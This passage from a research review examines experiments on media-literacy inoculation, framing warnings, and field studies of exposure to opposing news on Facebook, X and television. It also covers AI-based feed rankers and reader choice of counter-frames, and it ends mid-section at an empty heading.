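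Inoculation researchers have replied with a re-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, with no increase in response bias. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found instead that inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter in judging news but no better at telling the two apart.

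The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the first analysis impressive but notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If their fake headlines are unrealistically easy to recognize as false, pooling more of these experiments won't fix the problem. An older meta-analysis doesn't settle the question, because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious doubts about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

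The choice of test headlines could explain part of the conflict. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that suspicion alone can look like skill at telling true from false if the false items seemed plausible before the game and the true ones already seemed doubtful. The proportion of true items may also matter. In one study, players rated true items as more reliable after the game when half the items were true, but not when most were false.

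The games do seem to work better when they tell players whether their answers are right. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* reports six experiments, some of which added exercises that gave this feedback. The exercises improved discernment, mainly because players got better at recognising real news. The gains were small, at 0.06 to 0.19 SD in the three experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, but they suggest that a lesson on framing should include neutral articles and tell readers when they have been too suspicious. The yellow highlights in the sentence experiment did this to some extent, since a sentence without a highlight was an example of acceptable writing.

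### When advice about bias lowers belief in accurate news

Readers may not need much encouragement to be sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a gap of 1.12 SD), but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Training that only makes readers more suspicious therefore worsens their tendency to reject true news.

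A 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues tested whether advice about bias could avoid this, with about 2,000 participants each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Some got the usual tips for spotting misinformation. Others got tips for recognising partisan bias and identifying balanced reporting, which the researchers expected to cause less distrust. Other groups saw fact-checks or news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones.

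Americans who read the bias tips rated the true claims as less accurate by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.15 SD, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The tips did not measurably reduce their belief in the false claims. In Poland, accuracy ratings for the true claims fell by 0.16 points. The tips did not significantly change how well readers in either country told true claims from false ones, and they had no significant effects in Hong Kong.

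Stafford treats this study as independent evidence against inoculation, but a couple of posts with tips are a much weaker intervention than a game. The participants also judged whether claims were true, not whether articles were slanted. A reader who has just learned that accurate reporting can be one-sided might reasonably trust a bare claim a little less. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, which suggests that one short lesson probably does little lasting good and may do little lasting harm.

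### Literacy messages and partisan readers

The average effect of a media literacy lesson can hide the fact that people apply it only to the other political side. In *Media Literacy Messages and Hostile Media Perceptions*, Vraga and Tully showed people a short public service advertisement about media literacy along with a political programme whose host was neutral, conservative or liberal. The advertisement had no effect on liberals' ratings. Conservatives who saw it rated the neutral or conservative host higher and the liberal host lower.

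The higher ratings for the neutral host are encouraging because they suggest less hostile media perception. But readers who had become better at spotting slant should also have rated the conservative host lower. Instead, the message widened the gap between conservatives' ratings of the two partisan hosts, as motivated reasoning would predict. A recommender that put a similar message above an article challenging readers' views could help some of them dismiss the article.

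*Effectiveness of a News Media Literacy Advertisement* found that a media literacy advertisement strengthened people's beliefs about media literacy more when it appeared with a partisan programme than with a neutral one. Slanted material may make the lesson feel relevant, though stronger beliefs about media literacy do not guarantee better judgement.

Another experiment recorded how people used a simulated news site after seeing a news literacy message. About a week before the 2016 US presidential election, 522 people saw one of four literacy videos or an advertisement against texting while driving, according to News Co/Lab's *How news literacy messages can change the way people seek out news* (2019). Vraga and Tully's *Engaging with the other side* reports that Republicans in the control group favoured news from their own side more than Democrats did. With three of the four videos, this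 difference was no longer significant. This is limited evidence that the videos narrowed the gap, because a difference can lose significance without changing much. None of the videos affected how much people avoided news from the other side.

### Does seeing the frame protect opinions?

Few experiments point out a frame and then measure what people think about the issue. *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (Baumer, Polletta and colleagues, 2015) built on an earlier finding that Republicans were less likely to say they believed in "global warming" than in "climate change". The researchers asked people the same question using one of the two terms. For some, they also explained what framing is and highlighted the term.

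The researchers thought the highlighting might do nothing, might work like a pair of competing frames and send people back to their usual political positions, or might make them think about the assumptions behind the term and perhaps arrive at less polarised views. They compared this to an older experiment in which people reported being less happy with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer had drawn their attention to the weather, which let them discount the passing feeling it caused.

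Highlighting the term reduced its effect on whether people believed in climate change and who they thought should deal with it. This is the clearest evidence here that noticing a frame can weaken its effect. The results also suggested that opinions might become less polarised, though this refers to disagreement about climate change, not affective polarisation.

It is also an unusually easy case, because the two versions differed in a single term and the researchers showed people which one. Readers can probably discount a word more easily than a consideration such as the risk of default. The 2022 experiment with warnings and highlights on whole articles could not test whether they help readers discount such considerations, because the articles' slant had no detectable effect on opinions.

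Baumer and colleagues explained framing in general, but campaigners usually warn people only about the other side's framing. Niederdeppe, Gollust and Barry (2014) tested such a warning in the debate over taxes on sugary drinks. It named soda companies as the tax's main opponents, explained why they framed the issue as they did, and answered their frames with strong arguments for the tax. Immediately afterwards, people who had read it supported the tax more than a control group did. At a follow-up, exposure to strong frames against the tax cancelled this effect.

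The immediate gain may have come from the arguments for the tax and not from any new ability to resist framing. The follow-up did test resistance, but its result is hard to interpret. If the same opposing frames pushed people who hadn't been warned below the control group's level of support, then the warning partly protected the people who ended up level with that group. Niederdeppe and colleagues describe their result as a failure to increase support for the tax, which is the outcome a campaigner would care about. For a recommender, the warning would also have failed if it had stopped readers from being persuaded by the soda companies' better arguments.

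A recent study of climate disinformation suggests that one-sided warnings need not make people reject accurate points from the other side. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* separated false statements in favour of delaying climate action from true ones. An inoculation that stressed accuracy made people slightly better at identifying the false statements (0.11 SD) and had a negligible effect on how they judged the true ones. This analysis was exploratory and used single statements. An article that frames climate policy around its costs would be a harder test, since every sentence in it could be true.

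## Field experiments that change people's news feeds and viewing

Most of the experiments so far took place in a single sitting, with articles the researchers had picked. In field experiments, researchers change what people see on television or in their own Facebook or X feeds for days or months, and then ask them about politics. Any effect has to last despite everything else people read and hear in that time.

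These experiments changed which outlets or posts people saw, rather than how a single event was framed. A conservative who starts following a left-leaning outlet might see the "sham" article, but without the "deal" article next to it, and most of the outlet's other posts will be about something else. A new outlet also brings different topics, facts and tone, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of framing. They can show whether weeks of opposing news soften or harden people's views, which the theories disagree about.

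People in a field experiment can also ignore what the researchers offer them. The usual solution is to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, and then estimate the effect on those who accepted:

effect on people who accept = effect of the offer ÷ share who accept

If an offer changes the average answer by 0.03 SD and half the people accept it, the effect on those people is 0.06 SD, assuming the offer didn't affect the rest. The smaller figure is the better guide to what would happen across a site's whole audience.

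### Opposing views from politicians and from news outlets

Much of the fear of backfire comes from an experiment on Twitter, now X, in late 2017. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts.

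Before and after the month, participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points (about 0.11 SD) more conservative than those who did not (p = .008). Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance. By a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between the two parties' reactions is only borderline statistically significant.

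The estimated effect on Republicans rises with compliance and reaches 0.60 points for the 53 people who answered every question about the posts correctly. This rise mostly follows from the division above, so it is weak evidence that more attention produced more backfire. These 53 were about 17% of the Republicans who got the offer. If they accounted for the entire 0.12-point shift, they would have had to move by roughly 0.7 points on average (the researchers' fuller model gives 0.60). Republicans who only skimmed the posts may have moved too, in which case 0.60 is too high.

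Bail and colleagues could not identify why Republicans' views shifted. Besides more opposing arguments, the liberal account showed them more politics in general and more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities. Many of the posts also came from political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) used news outlets instead, in a much larger experiment on Facebook. In February and March 2018, 37,494 Americans completed a first survey. At the end, Levy randomly invited some to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and others to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. A control group got no invitation. Nobody received money for subscribing, and 48% of the people invited to follow opposing outlets chose at least one.

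About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Affective polarisation was 0.03 SD lower among people invited to follow opposing outlets than among those invited to follow agreeable ones, or 0.06 SD lower for those who subscribed. On the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 degrees for subscribers, but this result was not significant at the usual threshold. The change came mainly from better feelings towards the other party.

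Opinions did not detectably change. Levy combined answers to 20 questions about issues and politicians in the news, such as the new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in US elections. The slant of the outlets shifted the answers by 0.005 standard deviations, and the confidence interval rules out a shift of more than 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy also found no evidence that liberals or conservatives had moved away from the views of the outlets they were invited to follow.

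People therefore felt slightly better about the other party without agreeing with it more. Levy found no strong effect on their knowledge of the news, and no significant change in how extreme they thought each party was. The largest change was in whether they found it difficult to see things from a party's point of view. Levy suggests that people learned the other side's reasons but did not find them very important. In the budget deal example, a conservative could understand why liberals worry about a default and still give the debt more weight. That would fit the weighted-average account of framing, though the experiment did not test it directly.

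The comparison between the two kinds of outlet is more reliable than a comparison with the control group, because people in the control group, who got no invitation, were more likely to answer the second survey (49% compared with 46%). When Levy compared each group with the control group, the opposing outlets seemed to account for most of the difference.

Levy proposes two reasons why these results differ from those on Twitter. First, people may find opposing politicians and opinion leaders more upsetting than opposing news outlets, a difference that *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also notes. Second, payment may keep people reading things they would otherwise avoid. A conservative who gets angry at MSNBC could turn down Levy's invitation, but might put up with the Twitter account for the money.

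In a 2022 experiment, Andreu Casas, Ericka Menchen-Trevino and Magdalena Wojcieszak paid liberals to read articles on strongly conservative sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read articles on strongly left-wing sites such as *Mother Jones*. They found little sign of backfire in either opinions or affective polarisation, even though these conditions should make it likely. Payment alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the Twitter result.

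### A few more posts or thirty hours of television

Levy's invitations changed only a small part of what people saw. Among participants who let Levy track their browsing, the invitation to follow opposing outlets added 31 posts from those outlets over two weeks, while people in the control group saw 2,335 posts of all kinds. It also led to 1.3 more visits to the outlets' websites. Facebook's ranking kept these numbers low by showing subscribers fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones.

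Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, instead reduced how much agreeable material people saw. The team included researchers from Facebook's owner, Meta, so it could change the feed directly. For three months around the 2020 US election, it pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The study covered 23,377 consenting users, about half of them in a control group. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw.

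The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, positions on issues and ideological extremity. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 SD among the participants, which is smaller than the effect of Levy's invitations.

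A likelier explanation is that the treated group saw only slightly more news from opposing sources. Sources that leaned neither way filled more of the freed space than opposing ones did. The share of posts from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, or roughly 16 more posts a day. These included posts that weren't news, such as holiday photos from friends with different politics. News made up about 7% of the typical user's feed, and if the same was true of the extra posts, people saw about one more news item from an opposing source a day.

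Television allows a much larger dose of different news. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered a random 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for about seven hours a week throughout September 2020, or 30 hours in total. According to Truth or Fiction, which quotes the paper, 92% of the viewers called themselves Republicans, and they reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week.

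The people who switched became more supportive of voting by mail and more negative about President Trump and Republican politicians, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. They also believed less misinformation about Joe Biden, according to PolitiFact. Theories of motivated reasoning give good reason to expect these viewers to harden their existing views instead, especially two months before an election. Their party identification and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing did not change. This may be partly because voting by mail was a fairly new controversy for most people, whereas many had probably settled their views on race or climate long before.

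These viewers came to like their own side's politicians less and changed some of their opinions. In Levy's experiment, participants' feelings towards the other party improved, but their opinions did not change.

### What Fox viewers came to believe about Fox

Broockman and Kalla's experiment is the only one of these that also shows what people came to believe about their usual outlet's slant. They studied what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this means a network decides whether to report something according to whether it helps the network's political side. Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch* quotes the paper's distinction between filtering and two better-known mechanisms, agenda setting and framing. Agenda setting would mean giving the budget deal more airtime than other subjects, framing would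 mean presenting it as a sham or a success, and filtering would mean leaving out its cost because that embarrasses the president.

After the month of watching CNN, viewers were less likely to agree that Fox would discuss negative things Trump had done, and more aware that a channel sets its own agenda. Their perceived bias rose for an outlet on their own side. Hostile media perception does not predict this, because these viewers came to see Fox as protecting a president most of them supported.

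The change may well have made their judgements more accurate. TheWrap's *Researchers Paid Fox News Viewers to Watch CNN* reports that Broockman and Kalla found the two networks covered different topics during the experiment. They did not assume CNN was more objective, and said they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox under a Democratic president.

Omissions are hard to notice without other coverage for comparison, as the ratings of the AI-rewritten FEMA article suggested. Watching a second channel for a month gives viewers that comparison, even though nobody shows them the two networks' reports on the same event side by side.

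Still, viewers who learn that Fox leaves out some stories may not have learned to recognise how it frames the rest. The experiment also can't show that becoming more aware of bias changed viewers' opinions. CNN may have changed their opinions directly by giving them new information, and they could have reached their conclusions about Fox separately.

### AI that moves hostile posts up or down

Newer experiments use AI to classify posts by what they say rather than who published them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan co-operation.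 The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them, and about one in ten posts in participants' feeds did.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The extension left their feeds unaltered for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics, and the treated group saw 23% more hostile posts than the control group.

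People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more were 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but two separate experiments with opposite treatments and opposite results are more convincing than either alone. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

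Short surveys inside the feed found that anger fell by about five points out of 100 when the extension removed hostile posts and rose by about five when it added them. A survey after the study found no lasting effect on emotions.

The posts that made people's feelings colder came from their own side, so the result is not evidence that opposing news backfires. It does strengthen the suspicion from the German recommender experiment that negative material increases affective polarisation, because the X experiment randomly assigned who saw more hostility. A site that recommends counter-frames therefore has reason to check how hostile an article is as well as which side it supports.

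### Five AI rankers over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five AI-based rankers, including three chosen through a competition among researchers, on 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person saw feeds ordered by one of these rankers or, in the control group, by the platforms' normal ranking. The table shows how much each ranker changed an index of affective polarisation, which combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party.

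| Ranker | What it did | Effect (SD) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044 | ±0.033 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down | −0.042 | ±0.033 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | ±0.037 |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | ±0.037 |
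| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would value | −0.011 | ±0.035 |
| All five together | | −0.027 | ±0.024 |

With their results pooled, the five rankers reduced the thermometer gap between the parties by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. On its own, that result just misses the usual threshold for significance. People seemed to warm to the other party and cool towards their own by similar amounts, although neither change was significant separately. Up to half of the reduction may therefore come from people cooling towards their own party, which is less welcome than warming to the other.

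The pooled result for the index has a p-value of about .02. The index was one of ten main outcomes, so the result would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the rankers shared a control group. If that group were slightly more polarised by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarisation.

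#### Adding news from across the spectrum

Add News is the ranker most like a news recommender. Its designers chose outlets that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both rated reliable. They drew a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate outlets and a quarter from right-leaning outlets. A language model then compared these posts with what each person had recently been shown, and the ranker inserted the best matches, which could make up at most 15% of the person's feed.

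The designers balanced the overall pool of news articles but not the articles each person saw. Someone whose feed was full of conservative topics could have received mostly right-leaning articles on those topics. The ranker also was not designed to pair accounts of the same event. Its effect could come from opposing news, from reliable news of any slant, or from everything else taking up less of the feed.

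Knowledge does not seem to explain this. The researchers showed people five recent headlines, some of them altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. People with added news did no better than the control group, and the five rankers together had no effect on scores. A test of five headlines is crude, but Levy also found less hostility without much learning.

People whose feeds had added news also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 SD on an index that covered, for instance, whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. A company that chose rankers by user satisfaction would have rejected this one.

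#### Posts that both parties would value

Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with other posts on those topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each possible replacement. A post had to score at least 3 for both to be used. If less than 15% of a feed was political, the ranker added more of these posts.

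It had no significant effect on affective polarisation. The researchers did not systematically check the model's estimates of what partisans would value against real people's reactions, so the estimates may have been wrong, as other models' were for the MSNBC headlines. Posts that please both sides may also do little to explain why the sides disagree.

The estimates for adding news and for seeking shared approval differ by 0.033 SD. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the table does not show that only adding news works.

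Challenging Stereotypes drew on the idea of "surprising validators", credible sources on a person's own side who challenge that side's beliefs. Stray and colleagues cite the economist Edward Glaeser and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for this idea. The ranker looked for posts such as one in which a prominent conservative supports a Democratic politician. The estimated effect was small and could be zero, and people reported worse experiences with this ranker too.

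### Why the results differ

| Study | People and length | Issue opinion | Affective polarisation | Beliefs about an outlet's slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 1,652, one month | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative; no clear change for Democrats | – | – |
| Levy | 17,635 in the second survey, two months | No detectable change | 0.03 SD lower than with agreeable outlets | – |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377, three months | No detectable change | No detectable change | – |
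| Broockman and Kalla | 763, one month | Moved away from typical Fox views on some current issues | Cooler towards Republican politicians | Less confident that Fox would report Trump's failings |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, ten days | – | About 2 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts | – |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | – | 0.027 SD lower | – |

These studies agree that the effect on feelings is small and usually in the hoped-for direction, but not on its exact size. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with 2.1 in the earlier X experiment and 0.96 in Levy's, and suggest that the research may be producing replicable results. But the three figures are not directly comparable. The 2.1 degrees refers only to warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 refers to the gap in warmth between the two parties. Levy's 0.96 covers only people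 who subscribed, and the figure for everyone invited is 0.58.

The amount of exposure explains some of the differences in how opinions changed across these experiments. Thirty hours of CNN changed several opinions, while the couple of extra posts a day from Levy's invitations did not. Yet the Twitter account posted about 700 messages in a month, more than 20 times as many as Levy's invitations added in two weeks, and Republicans' opinions moved in the opposite direction. More exposure can apparently strengthen whatever effect the material has, including an unwanted one.

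Paying people gets them to see material they would normally skip, so it should reveal backfire among those who dislike the material most. But the Fox viewers were also paid, and they moved towards CNN's coverage. The source is therefore a more plausible explanation for the backfire on Twitter than the payment. CNN is a news organisation that reports events at length, whereas the Twitter account mixed news with short messages from politicians and campaigners trying to win arguments.

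The format may also matter, because a post usually contains only a headline or a sentence or two, which can convey the other side's conclusion but seldom its reasons. Levy's participants saw dozens of new posts but opened only one or two more pages on the outlets' sites. A recommender that gets someone to read a whole second article would present more of the argument than these feeds did, though far less than a month of television.

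Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions are especially hard to change during a contentious election. That may be true of how people vote, but Fox viewers changed their minds about voting by mail during the same campaign. The timing could even have helped, because the rules for mail voting were in the news and many people were still learning them.

No experiment varied these conditions one at a time. The studies compared above differ in many ways at once, so the comparisons can suggest reasons but can't establish them.

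### How well the fear of backfire has held up

The only clear backfire in these experiments is the shift among Republicans on Twitter. The shift was statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted that conservatives would be more prone to backfire than liberals. But it was small, did not reliably appear among Democrats, and followed exposure to a mixture of politicians, activists and media. Bail and colleagues warned against assuming that opposing views would polarise people in every setting.

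Later studies mostly found little or no backfire. Levy looked for it among both liberals and conservatives in a sample ten times as large and found none. Strongly partisan sites produced little of it, and Fox viewers, who seemed likely to show it, moderated some of their views. Even before these studies, two attempts to replicate the backfire effect of factual corrections had failed, as Bail and colleagues acknowledged.

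The field experiments are better evidence against hardening than the before-and-after studies of students are for it, because they had comparison groups. Their results support the view that partisans give opposing arguments too little weight, moving towards them slightly or not at all.

Backfire could still occur in groups too small for an average to reveal. A site that recommended mostly posts by opposing politicians would also resemble the Twitter experiment more than the others, and nobody has shown that that experiment's result was a fluke.

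A more common problem may be that people enjoy the site less. Levy found weak evidence that people used Facebook less after being invited to follow opposing outlets. In the six-month experiment, participants reported the worst experiences with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Diverse Approval also added posts from outside people's feeds, but it chose posts meant to appeal to both parties and did not significantly worsen people's experiences. Readers who are regularly shown opposing articles may close the app well before their opinions harden.

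## Studies of what readers choose when other viewpoints are offered

Readers who dislike opposing articles can scroll past them without leaving the app. In many experiments on counter-frames, researchers have people read the second article. A real site can only offer it, so the effect also depends on how many readers open it and what else they choose to read.

### When people pick their own articles

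Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, tested whether a counter-frame still works after people have had time to read what they like. They recruited 547 students and local residents for four weekly sessions in the winter after the US health care reform of 2010. In the first session, some people read two articles that framed universal government insurance as a remedy for unequal care, and others read two that framed it as too expensive. In the last session, each group read two articles with the opposite frame. Pretest participants had rated the two frames about equally effective.

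The groups did different things in the two sessions in between. Some read only about unrelated subjects, such as 3-D films. Some had to read four more articles per session with the frame they had started with. The rest had 15 minutes on a website with 35 articles and could read as many as they liked. Four of the articles used the first frame, four used the opposite frame, and the others covered health care from other angles, other political issues or nonpolitical subjects.

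The table shows average support for government insurance on a seven-point scale after the first and last sessions. A control group that read nothing about health care stayed at about 4.9.

| Between the two frames, people | Inequality first, cost last | Cost first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing relevant | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| Had to read more of the first frame | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |
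| Chose their own articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |

When people read nothing relevant in between, their opinions followed the latest frame, as expected if people judge from memory. Those who chose their own articles were instead influenced more by the first frame. Even after the groups that started with different frames had read both, about two-thirds of the original gap between them remained (1.24 of 1.82 points). They had also become more certain of their opinions, and they rated the last articles as less effective than the control group rated its own.

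Participants' choices were only mildly one-sided. They opened eight or nine articles per session, and on average about one of these used either the inequality or the cost frame. Those who had started with the inequality frame opened about one more inequality article than cost article per session. Those who had started with the cost frame favored cost articles by a slightly smaller margin.

Druckman and colleagues conclude that this biased search made the first opinion stick. The evidence that the search was the cause is weaker than the evidence that the opinion stuck. They did not randomise which articles people picked, and after they adjusted for people's first opinions, the picks predicted final opinions only weakly. Spending more time on the subject may have been enough to make people surer of their opinions. Also, final support in the group that started with inequality was not significantly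 higher than in the control group, so only the group that started with cost clearly kept its first opinion.

People who read one article of each kind in the first session later chose to read the two sides about equally, and their opinions stayed close to the control group's. A recommender may therefore do better to show an opposing frame beside the first article than to wait until the reader has formed a view.

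Everyone in the experiment still had to read the final articles, but on a news site, people that sure of their opinions might never have opened them.

### How often readers open the alternative

Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, measured this on Blendle, a Dutch service that collects articles from many newspapers. Their software looks for the four parts of a frame in Entman's definition. It takes the problem from the headline and opening paragraphs, the causes and moral judgements from the middle, and the remedy from the end. After scoring how much the articles differ on each part, it picks recommendations one at a time by

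score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the articles already picked

For two weeks, 2,076 users saw three recommended opinion pieces below certain articles. The researchers randomly assigned each user to software that recommended pieces based only on relevance (λ = 1) or only on difference (λ = 0).

Among people who finished the original article, 8.7% opened any given recommendation picked for difference, compared with 11% for one picked for relevance, a gap that could be due to chance. All three recommendations together drew 25 clicks per 100 readers when picked for difference and 31 when picked for relevance, a statistically significant gap. Mulder and colleagues call the two groups' reading behavior largely comparable, but a fall of about a fifth in clicks would matter to most publishers. Among readers who opened a recommended article, the two groups were about equally likely to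 finish it and to mark it as a favorite.

Opposing views may explain little of the drop in clicks. In earlier tests, choosing articles only for how different they were cut the average relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27, so some of these recommendations may have been off topic. The software can also treat two articles as different because they discuss separate aspects of the coronavirus, even if they agree. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they had noticed another viewpoint.

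The click rates are probably higher than an ordinary site would get, because the study only included users who had clicked on at least four recommendations in the previous two weeks.

Presentation also affects whether people open an article. On Blendle, differently framed articles got more clicks if they had a picture or many favorites, but better articles may attract both favorites and clicks. In *Understanding How News Recommender Systems Influence Selective Exposure*, Seddik, Knudsen and colleagues randomized the layout instead. They gave 744 Americans five minutes on a mock news site with 50 items. Five favored the Democrats, five favored the Republicans, and the rest were not political. Some people saw the items in random order. Others saw their own party's articles either at the top, with three enlarged, or further down in smaller boxes.

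A rough conversion of the published model gives a typical participant a 5% chance of opening any given article that favored their own party when the order was random. It gives 16% when the article was at the top and 1% when it was further down. Size and position changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The effect of party was much smaller. When articles appeared in random order, the odds of readers opening one from their own side were about 2.3 times the odds of them opening one from the other side. This preference was no longer significant when Seddik and colleagues included the non-political items in the comparison.

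Putting a counter-frame low on the page could therefore lose it most of its potential readers. But the main estimates combine opposing articles with non-political ones, so they don't show how many readers an opposing article gains from being at the top. The researchers also left out people who clicked on nothing, who on a real site would count as not having read the counter-frame.

### Do people follow one-sided news because they want it?

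Data on what people see and visit online show that much news reading is one-sided, and more so through some channels than others. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, cite research finding that the news people reach through Facebook is 2.5 times as polarised as the news they reach through search engines. On Facebook, content from pages people follow is more than twice as politically segregated as content from their friends. These pages supply 41% of the news in people's feeds, so which pages people choose to follow greatly affects what they see.

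One explanation is preference, meaning that people follow outlets that share their politics because they enjoy them or think them more reliable. If so, reminding people that they can change the pages they follow should have little effect, but new information about the outlets should lead some to switch. The other is inertia, where people start following pages by accident and rarely reconsider them. In that case, a reminder should have a large effect, and information without a reminder should have little.

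Braghieri and colleagues tested these predictions in a five-week experiment in early 2025 with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. One group saw a list of 12 popular outlets they did not follow, chosen from across the political spectrum, and up to 12 they already followed. They could follow or unfollow each with one click, and nobody paid or urged them to. A second group got information about outlets' reliability but no list. Two more groups got the list and information about either reliability or slant, and a control group got nothing.

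Of the people who saw only the list, 71% changed at least one page. They had added an average of 1.90 pages by the end of the experiment, compared with 0.09 for people who got only information. Across the three groups with the list, the overall slant of the pages people followed fell by 0.24 SD, and the change was still there four weeks later.

Overall slant here means how far the average of someone's pages lies from the political centre, so a person who follows one strongly liberal page can reduce their slant to zero by adding an equally conservative one. People did roughly this. They mainly added outlets from the other side and did not significantly shift towards centrist ones. The share of opposing pages more than tripled.

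#### How strong is the case for inertia?

People's accounts of their habits also point to inertia. Only 28% said they usually follow a news page after searching for it. The rest said they follow pages after seeing a shared post or a suggestion from Facebook. When asked to describe their ideal mix of pages, people with slanted mixes typically described a less slanted one. The average gap was about the distance between MSNBC and the *New York Times*. People might describe a more balanced ideal than they really want, but their later choices did move toward balance.

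Liberals still wanted a mix of news that leaned left, and conservatives wanted one that leaned right. The experiment shows only that many people's pages were more one-sided than they wanted.

The list was also more than a reminder, because it showed people opposing outlets and made them easy to follow. In the following four weeks, only 6.3% of people who got the list without extra information added an outlet that wasn't on it. People weren't just clicking at random, since their choices differed clearly from random choices that Braghieri and colleagues simulated from the list. But no group got a reminder with a lopsided list, or a reminder with no list. Some of the fall in slant may therefore come from the balance of the list, and a site that filled it with outlets its readers already agreed with might get the opposite result.

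A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation. An extra group also got the list and the reliability information, but the researchers gave up their access to these people's Facebook pages before people made their choices, then unexpectedly asked for it back a month later. The average reliability of the pages this group followed had risen about as much as in the group whose choices the researchers could see.

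People who follow a page often don't read it. Among people who let the researchers track their computer browsing, following a new page raised the chance of visiting that outlet's website in the next month by about 10.6 percentage points. That more than doubled the chance, but it means only about one new follow in ten produced a visitor who would not have come anyway. Visits on phones weren't counted. In Levy's earlier Facebook experiment, many people similarly agreed to follow outlets with opposing views, but few opened their articles.

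The experiment didn't measure opinions or affective polarisation. People who got the list followed a more balanced set of pages afterwards and trusted the news on Facebook slightly more, but they did not report significantly less slant in it. Perceived bias may be slow to respond to a real change in a person's news, or the survey question may have been too coarse to detect the change.

### Control without variety

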